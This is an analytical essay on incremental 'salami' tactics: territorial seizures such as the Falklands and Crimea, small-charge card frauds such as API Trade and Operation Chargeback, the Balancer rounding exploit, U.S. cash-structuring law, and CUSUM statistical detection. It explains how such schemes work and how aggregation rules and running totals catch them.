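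The marines were too few to hold Stanley, but their presence meant that Argentina had to capture British servicemen to take it. Altman calls such a force a tripwire and thinks tripwires are often the best way to deter a fait accompli. His example is West Berlin, where the Western garrison could not have defeated the Soviet army but made it impossible to take the city without a fight. The Falklands show that a tripwire can fail to deter an attack and still help bring about the response it threatens, which is the worst result for both sides. Altman also warns that deploying a tripwire can itself be a provocation, or even a fait accompli, as China argues of the ship grounded at Second Thomas Shoal.

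### Georgia, Crimea and the invasion of 2022

In 2008 Russia fought a five-day war with Georgia and detached two Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia. It later signed treaties tying their armies and economies to its own, and the fences around them gradually moved farther into Georgia. In 2014, after a revolution in Ukraine, Russia annexed Crimea and incited a separatist war in the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk. The United States responded with sanctions but did not send troops to fight.

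Altman (2021) wrote in *The Future of Conquest* that "today, conquest looks like what Russia did in Crimea". Five months later, on 24 February 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine from several directions and sent troops towards Kyiv. By Altman's definitions this was brute force, because Russia aimed to defeat Ukraine and dictate terms to it. The invasion shows that a state can give up slicing when it wants something that small seizures won't achieve, though one case doesn't refute his finding about the general trend.

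One explanation for the 2022 invasion is that the weak responses of 2008 and 2014 taught Moscow to expect another. A second is that Moscow invaded because slicing had failed. If it mainly wanted influence over the whole of Ukraine, seizing Crimea was a poor way to get it, because it removed many pro-Russian voters from Ukrainian politics and turned most of the remaining ones against Russia. A harsher response in 2014 might have prevented the invasion if the first explanation is right, but might have made little difference if the second is. Both could be partly true, and the sequence of events fits either.

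Ukraine used the eight years after 2014 to build a much stronger army, which helped it hold Kyiv. Hungary's Smallholders, by contrast, had grown weaker with every cut. A responder that accepts a loss is better off if it then prepares for the next attack, but it has to prepare for one larger than another slice.

In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden's administration faced constant questions about its red lines. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, warned on 2 February that an adversary can ignore such lines, though they didn't think the United States should abandon them. Washington had threatened severe sanctions but ruled out sending troops to fight in Ukraine. The line was clear enough, but Russia evidently decided to accept the sanctions.

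### How often victims take the land back

Victims resist more often than they do in the best-known stories of salami slicing. By one count of limited land grabs, the victim tried immediately to reverse the loss in roughly two-thirds of cases and held back at first in the rest. Most attempts at reversal succeeded, so victims probably undid more than a third of all the seizures.

Attempts to reverse a seizure tend to succeed when the attacker realises that it has underestimated the victim's resolve and overestimated foreign support. It had expected an easy gain, so it often gives up when keeping the territory becomes harder. The 1999 Kargil conflict fits this pattern. Pakistani troops occupied heights on the Indian side of the ceasefire line in Kashmir. India fought its way back up the mountains, the United States pressed Pakistan to leave, and Pakistan withdrew.

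The high success rate among victims who tried to reverse a seizure doesn't mean that the others would have succeeded too, since states presumably try when they think they can succeed. Spain hardly tried in Florida, and it would be foolish to tell the Philippines that it could probably recover Mischief Reef because most attempts at reversal work. The success rate therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Maass's model, in which slicers choose gains that are hard to reverse.

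Victims tend to hold back only when the lost land isn't vital and they think restraint will bring a larger settlement or help them deal with a more urgent threat. Spain in 1818 fits this description, because it wanted a firm border and was trying to save the rest of its empire.

A victim can also respond by seizing territory itself. Altman suggests that if China took only the largest of the Senkakus, uninhabited islands that Japan controls and China claims, Japan might occupy the smaller ones. China would then have to decide whether to start a fight over them, but both countries would have troops on neighbouring islands, which isn't obviously safer.

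### Whether one seizure leads to another

A responder deciding whether to resist a first seizure needs to know how likely others are to follow. The United States, Argentina and Russia all seized more territory after their first seizures. But Maass chose Florida and Russia as cases partly because they involved the prospect of repetition, and the Falklands case is famous because it led to a war. Cases chosen this way can't be used to estimate how often first seizures are generally followed by others.

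Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the material or ethnic value of disputed land mostly doesn't explain why states have seized it since 1945. They think people more often seize territory "to be seen seizing it". Many are military officers who want a promotion or a political career, especially in countries where the army has a lot of political power.

The thesis *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means* similarly finds that domestic turbulence makes land grabs more likely. A government in trouble may take land that its opponents care about, even if it sees little value in the land. One of the thesis's cases is the Falklands, which Argentina's junta invaded while facing a bad economy and street protests.

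If these accounts are right, many land grabs are nearly the opposite of salami slicing, because an officer seeking fame needs people to notice, while a slicer wants each step to attract as little attention as possible. The next seizure would depend on the next ambitious general or the next crisis at home, so one success would be weaker evidence that another attempt will follow. A state that treated every grab as the start of a campaign would often overestimate its future losses and might fight unnecessarily.

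But careerism can also produce a series of seizures. Jackson's invasion of Florida didn't harm his career, and he became president in 1829. An officer who sees a colleague rewarded for taking a hill has a reason to take another. Punishing the state may then do less to prevent seizures than persuading it to stop rewarding the people responsible.

A better test would look at many similar border disputes and compare how often a seizure followed an earlier success, an earlier failure or no earlier attempt. Even then, repeated seizures on one border might only mean that the dispute was unusually bitter, and that the later ones would have happened without the first.

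### Seizures missing from the data

Data on attempts can't include the seizures that governments considered and decided against, so a red line that deters every attempt leaves no case to record. A list of land grabs would omit, for example, the island that China has not built at Scarborough Shoal and all the clear borders that nobody tries to cross. The data are therefore much better at showing where red lines are weak than how often they hold.

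Many slices are also too small for a dataset of conquests to capture. Extra patrols, a line of buoys and a floating platform don't conquer anything in the usual sense. China's largest expansion in the Spratlys took place on reefs it already occupied, so it seized no new territory. On land, a patrol may put up a hut on the wrong side of a border and take it down after two local commanders talk by phone, and no newspaper will report it. The data probably miss a great many small failures like this, along with some of the quietest successes.

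## Frauds that take tiny sums from many people

In the best-known version of the rounding fraud, a bank's programmer changes the software that calculates interest so that the leftover fractions of a cent go to the programmer. No customer would miss a fraction of a cent, but the fractions add up over the millions of interest payments a large bank makes.

### Fractions of a cent

Suppose a bank pays 0.2 percent interest this month on four accounts:

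| Balance | Exact interest | Nearest cent | Rounded down | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,243.17 | $2.48634 | $2.49 | $2.48 | 0.634¢ |
| $386.52 | $0.77304 | $0.77 | $0.77 | 0.304¢ |
| $5,019.84 | $10.03968 | $10.04 | $10.03 | 0.968¢ |
| $72.46 | $0.14492 | $0.14 | $0.14 | 0.492¢ |
| Total | $13.44398 | $13.44 | $13.42 | 2.398¢ |

An honest bank that rounds to the nearest cent pays its four customers $13.44 in interest. With the fraud, the customers get $13.42 and the programmer gets 2 cents, so an auditor who checks only the total will find nothing wrong. Two customers get a cent less than they should, and the other two get the same amount as under ordinary rounding. To catch the programmer, someone would have to recalculate individual accounts to the cent or ask why one account keeps receiving money that isn't interest on its own balance.

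The leftover averages about half a cent per payment, so a million accounts would bring in about $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year. A small bank with 10,000 accounts would yield only $50 a month.

Well-documented convictions for this exact crime are hard to find. *The Salami Technique*, from Snopes, a website that investigates popular stories, also retells a payroll version in which programmers take two cents a week from each employee. They credit the money to their own tax withholding accounts, and the tax authority sends it to them as refunds.

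Donn Parker, who studied computer crime for decades, included "salami techniques" among the methods in the 1989 manual he wrote for the U.S. Department of Justice. But he also warned in the manual that no valid statistics on computer crime existed, that companies reported few cases and that victims tried to deny their losses. A bank would have had a strong reason to keep quiet, because reporting the fraud would have meant admitting that its own software was stealing from its customers. We therefore can't tell from the lack of a famous conviction, or from the fame of the story, whether anyone did it.

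In a similar case in 1998, prosecutors in Los Angeles accused four men of fitting petrol pumps with computer chips that overstated how much petrol customers bought. The chips allegedly made the pumps accurate at exactly five and ten gallons, the amounts inspectors usually tested. The alleged scheme is an unusually clear example of a slicer who knows the responder's threshold. It came to light because drivers complained that they had paid for more petrol than their tanks could hold.

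### API Trade

In March 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, asked a federal court in Chicago to stop a much larger fraud. The case is named after API Trade, one of the front companies involved. According to the agency's court filing, *Federal Trade Commission's Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010), the fraudsters had taken more than $10 million since at least 2006 by charging more than 1.3 million credit and debit cards, whose holders had never had any contact with them. They generally charged each card only once, for between 20 cents and $10.

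The fraudsters needed merchant accounts, which let a business take card payments, so they invented more than a hundred businesses. Each had a website, a phone number and an address near a real company with a similar name. The fraudsters listed victims of identity theft as the owners, after checking the victims' credit scores. The websites seem to have stayed up only long enough for a card processor to look at them.

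The fraudsters also recruited at least 14 people in the United States through spam emails offering work as a finance manager. The recruits set up 16 companies, opened bank accounts and forwarded the money to accounts in Eastern Europe, Cyprus and Kyrgyzstan, for a promised commission of 5 to 10 percent. The FTC didn't name them as defendants because it wasn't clear whether they knew about the fraud.

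Computerwoche's *FTC says scammers stole millions using virtual companies* gives slightly different totals of 1.35 million cards and $9.5 million, or about $7 a card. It reports that victims noticed only 78,724 of the charges, just under 6 percent. "Noticed" probably means "disputed", because a cardholder who saw the charge but did nothing would have left no record. About one victim in 1,300 complained to the FTC.

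Six percent is a small share of the victims but a very high dispute rate for a business. Card networks have typically treated a rate of around 1 percent as a warning sign. This may be one reason the fraudsters needed to split the charges among many merchants as well as many victims. If they spread the charges evenly over a hundred businesses for four years, each business made fewer than ten a day and looked like a small online shop.

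In January 2009, well before the FTC went to court, the *Boston Globe* reported that internet complaint boards were full of comments about a mysterious charge of about 25 cents from "Adele Services". The FTC eventually had more than 1,000 complaints, along with evidence from a security manager at First Data, a card processor. The court froze the companies' assets and ordered them to stop operating while the case continued. When it filed the case, the FTC still didn't know who had organised the fraud or how they had obtained the card numbers.

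### Operation Chargeback

Most of API Trade's victims lost money only once, but the scheme that European authorities announced in November 2025 was meant to charge people every month. Eurojust (2025), the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, announced 18 arrests in the investigation, named Operation Chargeback. It described three networks that had allegedly signed people up for fake dating, pornography and streaming services between 2016 and 2021. The networks kept each monthly charge below €50 and gave it an obscure description. They also kept their websites out of search engines, so a cardholder who looked up the name on a statement would have found very little.

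Eurojust put the losses at €300 million or more and the attempted charges at over €750 million. heise online's *Operation Chargeback*, which draws on the German federal police's account, reports that some charges failed because the card details were out of date. It also reports that the networks used 2,000 fake websites, 500 shell companies and the details of about 4.3 million cardholders. Eurojust's figure of 19 million accounts evidently refers to subscriptions, since Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Koblenz's *International koordiniertes Vorgehen gegen Betrugs- und Geldwäschenetzwerke* (2025), a notice from the prosecutors in charge, counts more than 19 million subscriptions.

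On these figures, the networks took out more than four subscriptions per cardholder and received an average of about €16 from each. They could hardly have collected close to €50 a month for long on most of them, and many must have brought in a single small payment or nothing.

The case is still unresolved. In August 2026 the Koblenz prosecutors charged nine people and used lower figures, of more than three million cardholders, 18 million subscriptions and €260 million in losses, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Betrug mit Kreditkartendaten*. On 29 October the regional court in Koblenz released all nine from custody. It said that it couldn't establish a strong suspicion against them without extensive further investigation, as Unternehmen-Heute's *Nachermittlungen zu Kreditkartenbetrug* reports. The prosecutors are contesting the decision, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Generalstaatsanwaltschaft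 wehrt sich gegen Haftaufhebungen* (2026). The figures for this case are therefore allegations:

| | API Trade | Operation Chargeback |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each charge | 20 cents to $10, generally once | Under €50, monthly |
| Victims | About 1.35 million cards | 4.3 million cardholders, or over 3 million in the charges |
| Total taken | About $10 million | Over €300 million, or over €260 million in the charges |
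| Average loss per victim | About $7 | Roughly €70 to €90 |
| Share who complained | Just under 6 percent disputed the charge | Eurojust gave no figure |
| Duration | At least 2006 to early 2010 | 2016 to 2021 |
| How it came to light | Complaints and a card processor's evidence | A pattern across reports of suspicious transactions |

Germany's Financial Intelligence Unit, which collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other businesses, noticed the pattern across numerous separate reports and passed it on to the police and the financial regulator, according to stol.it's *4,3 Millionen Kreditkarten für Fake-Abos genutzt*. The alleged scheme had been running for about four years when the investigation began in December 2020, according to CDE Almería's *Operation Chargeback*. The arrests came almost five years later.

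### Rounding errors at Balancer

On 3 November 2025, someone used rounding errors to take well over $100 million in cryptocurrency from Balancer, an exchange that runs as software on Ethereum and several other blockchains. Its customers deposit tokens in shared pools, and a program lets anyone trade with a pool at a price calculated from the pool's holdings. The program works in whole numbers, so it has to round. In one kind of pool, a step in the calculation could round in the trader's favour.

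The error was about one of the smallest units into which a token can be divided, which makes no practical difference to a pool that holds many billions of units. But the attacker first made trades that reduced part of a pool's balance to a handful of units, where an error of one unit could be around 10 percent. Dozens of small trades then pushed the pool's calculated value far below its real value. The attacker bought shares in the pool at the low price and exchanged them for tokens at their real worth.

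The errors also compounded. In the bank story, a thousand stolen fractions are worth about a thousand times as much as one, but at Balancer each error distorted the numbers the program used for the next trade. If every trade lowered a price by 2 percent, sixty trades in a row would lower it by about 70 percent. A reviewer who judged the rounding error by its size in a single normal trade would have thought it harmless. Several security firms had examined Balancer's code before the attack.

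The bank's programmer has to wait because the accounts pay interest only once a month, and an auditor has another chance to look each month. The Balancer attacker put dozens of trades into a single blockchain transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all, so nobody could have seen the first trade and stopped the second. Parker noted in his 1989 manual that some automated crimes took less than three thousandths of a second.

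The Balancer attacker took the money much as in the rounding story, but the depositors' losses were large enough to notice. The loss became public almost immediately, and others in the industry recovered part of the money. The attacker didn't need to hide the total, because the money was gone before anyone could respond.

### Why victims let small charges go

Maass wrote his model for rival states, but his condition for accepting a loss, r > v(i + x), also applies to cardholders. The average charge in the API Trade case (i) was about $7. If disputing it takes half an hour and the cardholder values an hour at $15, r is $7.50. Even if the bank is certain to refund the money (v = 1), the cardholder does slightly better to accept the charge, as long as no further charges are coming (x = 0).

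The fraudsters also made complaining harder. Cardholders who called the number on their statement found it disconnected or reached a recording that asked them to leave a detailed message. Nobody returned their calls. In the Chargeback case, according to Eurojust, shell companies made it very difficult for victims to reverse the payments. In Maass's terms, these tactics raised r and lowered v.

Ignoring a 25-cent charge can still be a mistake, because the charge means a stranger has the card number. The next one could be for $2,000, so x isn't really zero. Some of the API Trade victims realized this and cancelled their accounts. People have even more reason to complain about a recurring charge, since half an hour spent stopping it could save them €30 every month. A scheme like the one alleged in the Chargeback case therefore depends more on people not noticing the charges, which may be why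 the networks worked so hard to make the descriptions obscure.

Most of the benefit of each complaint goes to other people. The API Trade scheme took about $2.4 million a year on average. If 5,000 more complaints had ended it a year earlier, they would have taken $37,500 worth of victims' time, at $7.50 each, and saved other cardholders more than sixty times as much. But no victim could expect their own complaint to make the difference, so each could reasonably leave it to somebody else. Victims of a single $10 million theft would have had enough at stake to report it themselves.

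### Who could have seen the total

The Philippine government can count the Chinese ships at Scarborough Shoal, and it suffers the whole loss. When a card fraud takes tiny sums from many people, no one both sees the whole fraud and suffers the whole loss. Responding to the fraud is much safer, though, because a bank can refund a charge and a court can freeze an account without risking a war.

In the API Trade case, a cardholder saw one charge. The cardholder's bank might have seen a few disputes about an unfamiliar business, while other banks saw disputes about other businesses. A card processor could see more, but the charges came through more than a hundred apparently unrelated merchants. The alleged victims in the Chargeback case lived in 193 countries, an average of about 22,000 cardholders per country over about five years. Both cases came to light when an agency combined reports it had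 received from many places. Rules that require banks to add up cash deposits rely on the same idea, but they can start from one customer's account.

The victims' losses didn't accumulate in one place either. A cardholder who kept perfect records would have found a loss of only $7 to API Trade, whereas the responder in the ten-slice illustration could have kept count and eventually seen that it was losing everything. The total exceeded the threshold for a federal lawsuit only once someone added up different people's losses.

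In 2008, American prosecutors charged a Californian, Michael Largent, with opening more than 58,000 online brokerage accounts under false names, including those of cartoon characters. Online brokers often send a deposit of a few cents or a couple of dollars to check that a new customer's bank account works. Largent collected tens of thousands of dollars of these deposits and later pleaded guilty. He took sums as small as API Trade's, but he took them from a few firms that could each search their own records for accounts with something in common, and his fraud lasted months rather than years.

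However, seeing the total isn't enough if the party that sees it profits from the fraud. German prosecutors allege that five senior employees of payment companies gave the networks access to the payment system knowing that the subscriptions were fraudulent. Eurojust said the arrested employees included compliance officers, whose job is to make sure that a company follows the law. If the allegations are true, some of the people best placed to add up the charges were helping to process them. The networks would then have needed small charges mainly to keep cardholders and their banks from asking questions.

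Late discovery also makes the money harder to recover. A bank can usually reverse a recent card payment, but the API Trade money was moving abroad throughout the scheme, so the FTC asked the court to act before the defendants knew about the case. In the Chargeback case, the authorities secured assets worth more than €35 million in Germany and Luxembourg, according to stol.it. That is about 12 percent of the €300 million they think the networks took.

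### The frauds nobody has found

We know only about the schemes that somebody found, and those are probably unusual. They ran for years and took money from more than a million people. Someone who copied API Trade's method but charged only 10,000 cards, once each, would have taken about $70,000. At the same rates of complaint, fewer than 600 people, spread over many banks, would have disputed the charge, and about eight would have written to the FTC. Those eight complaints would have named several different businesses, making them very easy to miss.

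The share of victims who complained could be misleading for the same reason. A scheme whose victims complained more often than API Trade's might have ended within weeks, before growing large enough for a federal case, while one whose victims complained less often might still be running. We also can't tell from the known cases whether most people who try this make any money. API Trade's organisers had to invent a hundred businesses, steal the identities of their supposed owners, recruit people to move the money and pay them commission, to collect about $7 at a time. Many would-be imitators may have given up or failed to get a merchant account.

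## Cash deposits kept under the reporting limit, and rules that count the total

No rule required anyone to add up the small card charges in the API Trade fraud, but American banks have had to add up cash transactions since 1987. They must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the government, and someone who wants to avoid the report can bring in the money in smaller amounts. In response, the Treasury told banks to add up each person's cash over the business day, and Congress made it a crime to split up cash to avoid the report.

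### The report, the daily total and the crime

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to help investigators follow criminals' money, and the Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972. The bank's form, a currency transaction report, lists the customer's name, address and taxpayer number. Filing one is not an accusation, and customers may deposit as much cash as they like.

An aggregation rule adds separate acts together before comparing the total with a threshold. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, explains the rule for cash. A bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they come to more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank counts transactions at all its branches together, and it counts night and weekend deposits on the next business day. It totals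 cash in and cash out separately. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that runs the reporting system, gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in a personal account and, later that day, $6,000 in an employer's account. If the bank knows that the same person made both deposits, it must report $11,000.

The count starts again every business day, so it is easy to get around. But the crime of structuring, in section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, covers cash transactions of any size, at any number of banks and on any number of days, if the person's purpose is to evade the report (FinCEN, 2025).

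Suppose someone has $36,000 in cash:

| Deposits | Must a bank report them? | Is it structuring? |
|---|---|---|
| $36,000 at once | Yes | No |
| $9,000 at each of four branches of one bank on Tuesday | Yes, if the bank knows one person made them | Yes, if the purpose was to avoid the report |
| $9,000 on a Saturday and $9,000 on the Monday, then the same a week later | Yes, $18,000 each Monday | Same condition |
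| $9,000 at one bank on each of four weekdays | No | Same condition |
| $9,000 at each of four banks on Tuesday | No | Same condition |
| A shop takes in $9,000 a day and deposits it daily for four days | No | No |

The deposits in the fourth and last rows look identical in the bank's records. They differ only in the customer's purpose, which the bank has to guess. If the bank knows or suspects that transactions totalling at least $5,000 are meant to evade the cash-reporting form, it must file a separate suspicious activity report. Investigators then have to find evidence of the purpose, such as a customer taking back part of a deposit after the teller mentions the cash-reporting form.

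### Ratzlaf v. United States

On 20 October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. The casino gave him a week to pay, and he came back with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment that large, but could accept a cashier's cheque, which a bank issues and guarantees, without reporting it. The casino provided a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. The banks also had to report large cash sums, so he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each, all from different banks. The aggregation rule did not catch this because no bank handled more than one purchase.

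A jury convicted Ratzlaf of structuring. The law at the time punished only people who broke it "willfully", and he said he hadn't known that splitting up the cash was illegal. The government thought it was enough that he knew about the report and tried to avoid it. Appeals courts had agreed with the government until one ruled the other way in 1993, according to a Justice Department manual for prosecutors.

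In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Ratzlaf. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Ignorance of the law is usually no defense, but the majority thought the word "willfully" in the statute had to add something, because structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". A shopkeeper might make two smaller deposits a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars or want to hide savings from a former spouse. The dissenters replied that anyone who knows about the report and takes trouble to avoid it is hardly innocent.

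The decision gave slicers an excuse, since few people have read section 5324 and it is hard to prove that a particular person has. Congress removed the excuse that September by giving the section its own penalty clause without the word "willfully". The clause, in FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, allows up to five years in prison, or ten if the person was breaking another law at the same time or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

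Prosecutors now have to show that the defendant knew about the reporting requirement and meant to avoid it, but not that the money came from a crime. Ginsburg's nervous shopkeeper therefore commits the same offence as a drug dealer hiding his income.

### Seizures of lawfully earned money

The government can also take structured money through civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against the money itself that doesn't require a conviction. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined how criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used this power between 2012 and 2015.

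In 83 percent of the sampled investigations, the money had a legal source and the inspector general's staff found no tax violation. These 231 cases cost the owners $17.3 million, or about $75,000 per case (ABA Banking Journal, 2017). Another 7.5 percent involved legal money and a tax violation, and 9.4 percent involved illegal activity or an illegal source. Most of the people with legal money ran businesses that take a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. Techdirt's *Investigation Finds IRS Seized Millions Of Dollars From Innocent Individuals* adds that the IRS processed seizures quickly and pressed owners to settle.

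Carole Hinders, one such owner, ran a small Mexican restaurant in Iowa. In 2013 the IRS took nearly $33,000 from her bank account. Her mother had told her that deposits under $10,000 saved the bank paperwork, so she routinely kept hers below that amount. She may well have broken the law on a strict reading, but she wasn't hiding the kind of activity it was written to detect.

The 83 percent figure comes from seizures based only on structuring, and investigators with good evidence of drug dealing had other charges to bring, so it doesn't mean that 83 percent of all structurers are otherwise law-abiding. It does show whom the IRS caught when it treated the pattern of deposits as enough to justify a seizure. A professional launderer can spread cash over many banks and people, whereas a restaurant owner with one account leaves a record that is easy to find and has an account worth seizing.

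Richard Weber, who headed the IRS investigators, replied that his staff had never violated the structuring laws, which don't distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money (*Accounting Today's IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*). He had a point, since Congress had written the law that way. The IRS had also changed its policy in October 2014, after complaints from owners. According to JD Supra, it said it would stop seizing lawful money for structuring alone unless the circumstances were exceptional and a senior official approved.

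Congress made the limit on seizures binding in July 2019 with the Taxpayer First Act. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner split it up to conceal another crime. An owner can also demand a prompt court hearing. The act restricts only seizures by the IRS, so structuring lawful money is still a crime.

### Thresholds and border orders in 2026

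The threshold is still $10,000, although prices have risen about sevenfold since 1972. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's auditors, calculates that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023. In real terms, the threshold has fallen by a little under 4 percent a year. This decline is drift rather than slicing, because nobody set out to make banks report deposits worth $1,400 in 1972 dollars.

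Banks and other businesses filed about 167 million of these reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 percent of them in FinCEN's search system in that time. An unopened report may still be useful, since nobody knows in advance which one an investigator will need. The reports may also help by pushing criminals to split up cash, which can itself look suspicious. But GAO found that if the limit had been adjusted for inflation since 1972, there would have been at least 90 percent fewer reports every year since 2014.

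Pressure to raise the threshold has grown. A House committee voted 30 to 24 for a bill that would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027. In July, lawmakers of both parties pressed FinCEN's director for an increase (*Roland, 2026, US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department might raise the thresholds and consider how long a bank has known a customer (*PYMNTS, 2026, Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*).

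Court (2026), in *Testimony of John Court*, went further and asked Congress, on behalf of the large banks, to abolish the aggregation requirement or at least raise the threshold. These proposals would have very different effects on slicing. With a $30,000 threshold and a daily total, a customer could deposit up to $30,000 a day without triggering a report. With a $10,000 threshold and no total, the same customer could deposit $10,000 per visit, as many times a day as they liked, without triggering one, though the bank might still become suspicious.

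Customers who stay below the threshold can attract attention for doing so. Anthony (2026), testifying for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the reasons banks give for filing reports of suspicious activity include that a transaction was under $10,000. FinCEN told banks in October 2025 that being near the threshold isn't enough by itself, and that they need some reason to suspect evasion.

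Near the Mexican border the government has moved the other way and lowered the threshold for money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and currency exchanges:

| Period | Cash transactions to report | Area |
|---|---|---|
| March to September 2025 | Over $200 | 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | $1,000 to $10,000 | The same areas |
| March to September 2026 | $1,000 or more | Parts of Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas |
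| September 2026 to March 2027 | $1,000 to $10,000 | Three counties in New Mexico and five in Texas |

The $200 threshold led to a court challenge and a temporary restraining order, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases new southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025). Injunctions still exempt some Texas businesses from FinCEN's current order, *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026).

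A lower threshold makes slicing more work but doesn't end it. Someone with $9,000 could once exchange it in a single visit without a report, but now needs ten visits of $900. Section 5324 also bans splitting transactions to evade these orders, and FinCEN encourages businesses to report customers who seem to be doing so. However, a smuggler can drive to a county the order doesn't cover, while a local worker who cashes a $1,000 pay cheque has to show identification and is recorded in a federal database.

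### The running total in statistics

Factories have a similar problem, although nobody is trying to evade detection. A machine can go slightly out of adjustment, so that each item it makes is a little wrong but still within the normal range. The traditional check, a Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from its target. The standard deviation measures how much readings ordinarily vary. The chart detects sudden, large faults well but is poor at detecting small, steady ones.

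In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page introduced an alternative, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. The version that watches for increases, as the statistics software company JMP describes it, keeps a running total S that starts at zero and changes with each reading:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the latest reading's distance above its normal level, in standard deviations. The allowance k is usually half the shift one wants to detect. An alarm goes off when the running total S rises above a limit h. Subtracting k each time brings the total back down while readings are normal. Keeping the total from falling below zero prevents a long run of low readings from hiding a later rise.

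Imagine a shop that counts its till every evening. Honest mistakes with change average out to zero and have a standard deviation of $10. The shop could investigate any day on which more than $30 is missing, or it could run a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, which in dollars means an allowance of $5 and a limit of $50. On day 4 a cashier starts taking $10 a day:

| Day | Missing from the till | Running total |
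|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$6 | 0 |
| 2 | $8 | 0 + 8 − 5 = 3 |
| 3 | −$11 | 0 |
| 4 | $14 | 0 + 14 − 5 = 9 |
| 5 | $2 | 6 |
| 6 | $17 | 18 |
| 7 | $5 | 18 |
| 8 | $21 | 34 |
| 9 | $8 | 37 |
| 10 | −$1 | 31 |
| 11 | $16 | 42 |
| 12 | $18 | 55, alarm |

No single day comes near $30, but the running total passes $50 on the ninth day of the theft, after the cashier has taken $90.

JMP has published average detection times for both methods, with these settings and with the charts watching for falls as well as rises. Multiplying each time by the daily theft gives the average amount the cashier would take before an alarm:

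| Stolen per day | Days to alarm, single-day limit | Days to alarm, CUSUM | Taken, single-day limit | Taken, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 370 | 465 | – | – |
| $2.50 | 281 | 139 | $703 | $348 |
| $5 | 155 | 38 | $775 | $190 |
| $10 | 44 | 10.4 | $440 | $104 |
| $20 | 6.3 | 4.0 | $126 | $80 |
| $30 | 2.0 | 2.6 | $60 | $77 |

The CUSUM detects a theft of $10 a day about four times as fast as the single-day limit does, and with fewer false alarms. The limit is slightly faster once thefts reach $30 a day, so a sensible shop would use both. But under either method, a cashier who takes $2.50 a day gets away with much more in total than one who takes $30. The CUSUM makes slicing slower and less profitable, but small enough thefts are still hard to distinguish from random shortages.

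These times also assume that the theft is steady, as a worn machine's error might be. A cashier who knew the formula could stop when the total reached $45. Each honest day would then lower the total by about $5, so the cashier could start again after about nine days. The shop could make this harder by keeping its settings secret, but the Treasury can't hide a threshold that it sets in public regulations.

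### What to add up, and for how long

Anyone who writes an aggregation rule, whether for cash deposits or for an AI agent's spending, has to choose the period it covers. With a $10,000 threshold on daily totals, a customer can deposit up to $2.5 million over 250 business days without a report. If banks applied the same threshold to yearly totals, they would have to report anyone who deposited an average of more than $40 per business day, including nearly every café. A rule that covers a longer period therefore needs to set a higher threshold or count fewer kinds of transactions.

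Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), car dealers and other merchants must add up cash instalments for one sale or for related sales, and the count can run for a year. If a customer buys a car by paying $4,000 in cash in each of March, June and September, the third payment triggers a report. The long period causes little trouble because few customers pay in cash instalments.

The rule also has to specify whose acts to count together. A bank must combine deposits by different people if it knows they are acting for the same person, which gives it some reason not to find out. The casino rule is stricter on this point because, according to CustomsMobile's *Aggregation*, the law treats a casino as knowing what its employees learn from its own books and logs. Combining too many people is also a problem, since some law enforcement agencies told GAO that large combined reports on unrelated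 parties were no use to them. Banks also can't add up deposits at other banks. That would take a central register of everyone's small cash transactions, which would mean a lot of surveillance of ordinary buying and selling.

Slicers can also switch to something the rule doesn't count. Banks add up only cash, and they don't add deposits to withdrawals, so someone who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day stays below the threshold on both totals.

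The rule needs some kind of reset, because a count that never returned to zero would eventually flag every regular customer. The bank's total resets at a known time, however suspicious that day's deposits were, so a customer who deposits $9,900 on Tuesday knows that Wednesday's deposits will count toward a new total. The CUSUM has no scheduled reset, and its total shrinks only as normal readings come in. The merchant's count continues until it triggers a report, then starts again.

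Finally, someone has to decide how many false alarms are tolerable. In the till example, the CUSUM wrongly flags an honest cashier once every 465 days on average. That may be acceptable for one till, but a chain with 100 tills would get a false alarm about every five days. When the crime is rare, a larger share of the alarms are false. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 cash customers are hiding a crime, and that an alarm flags 90 of them and just 1 percent of the others. It will flag 999 lawful customers and 90 criminals, so about 92 percent of the people flagged will have done nothing wrong.

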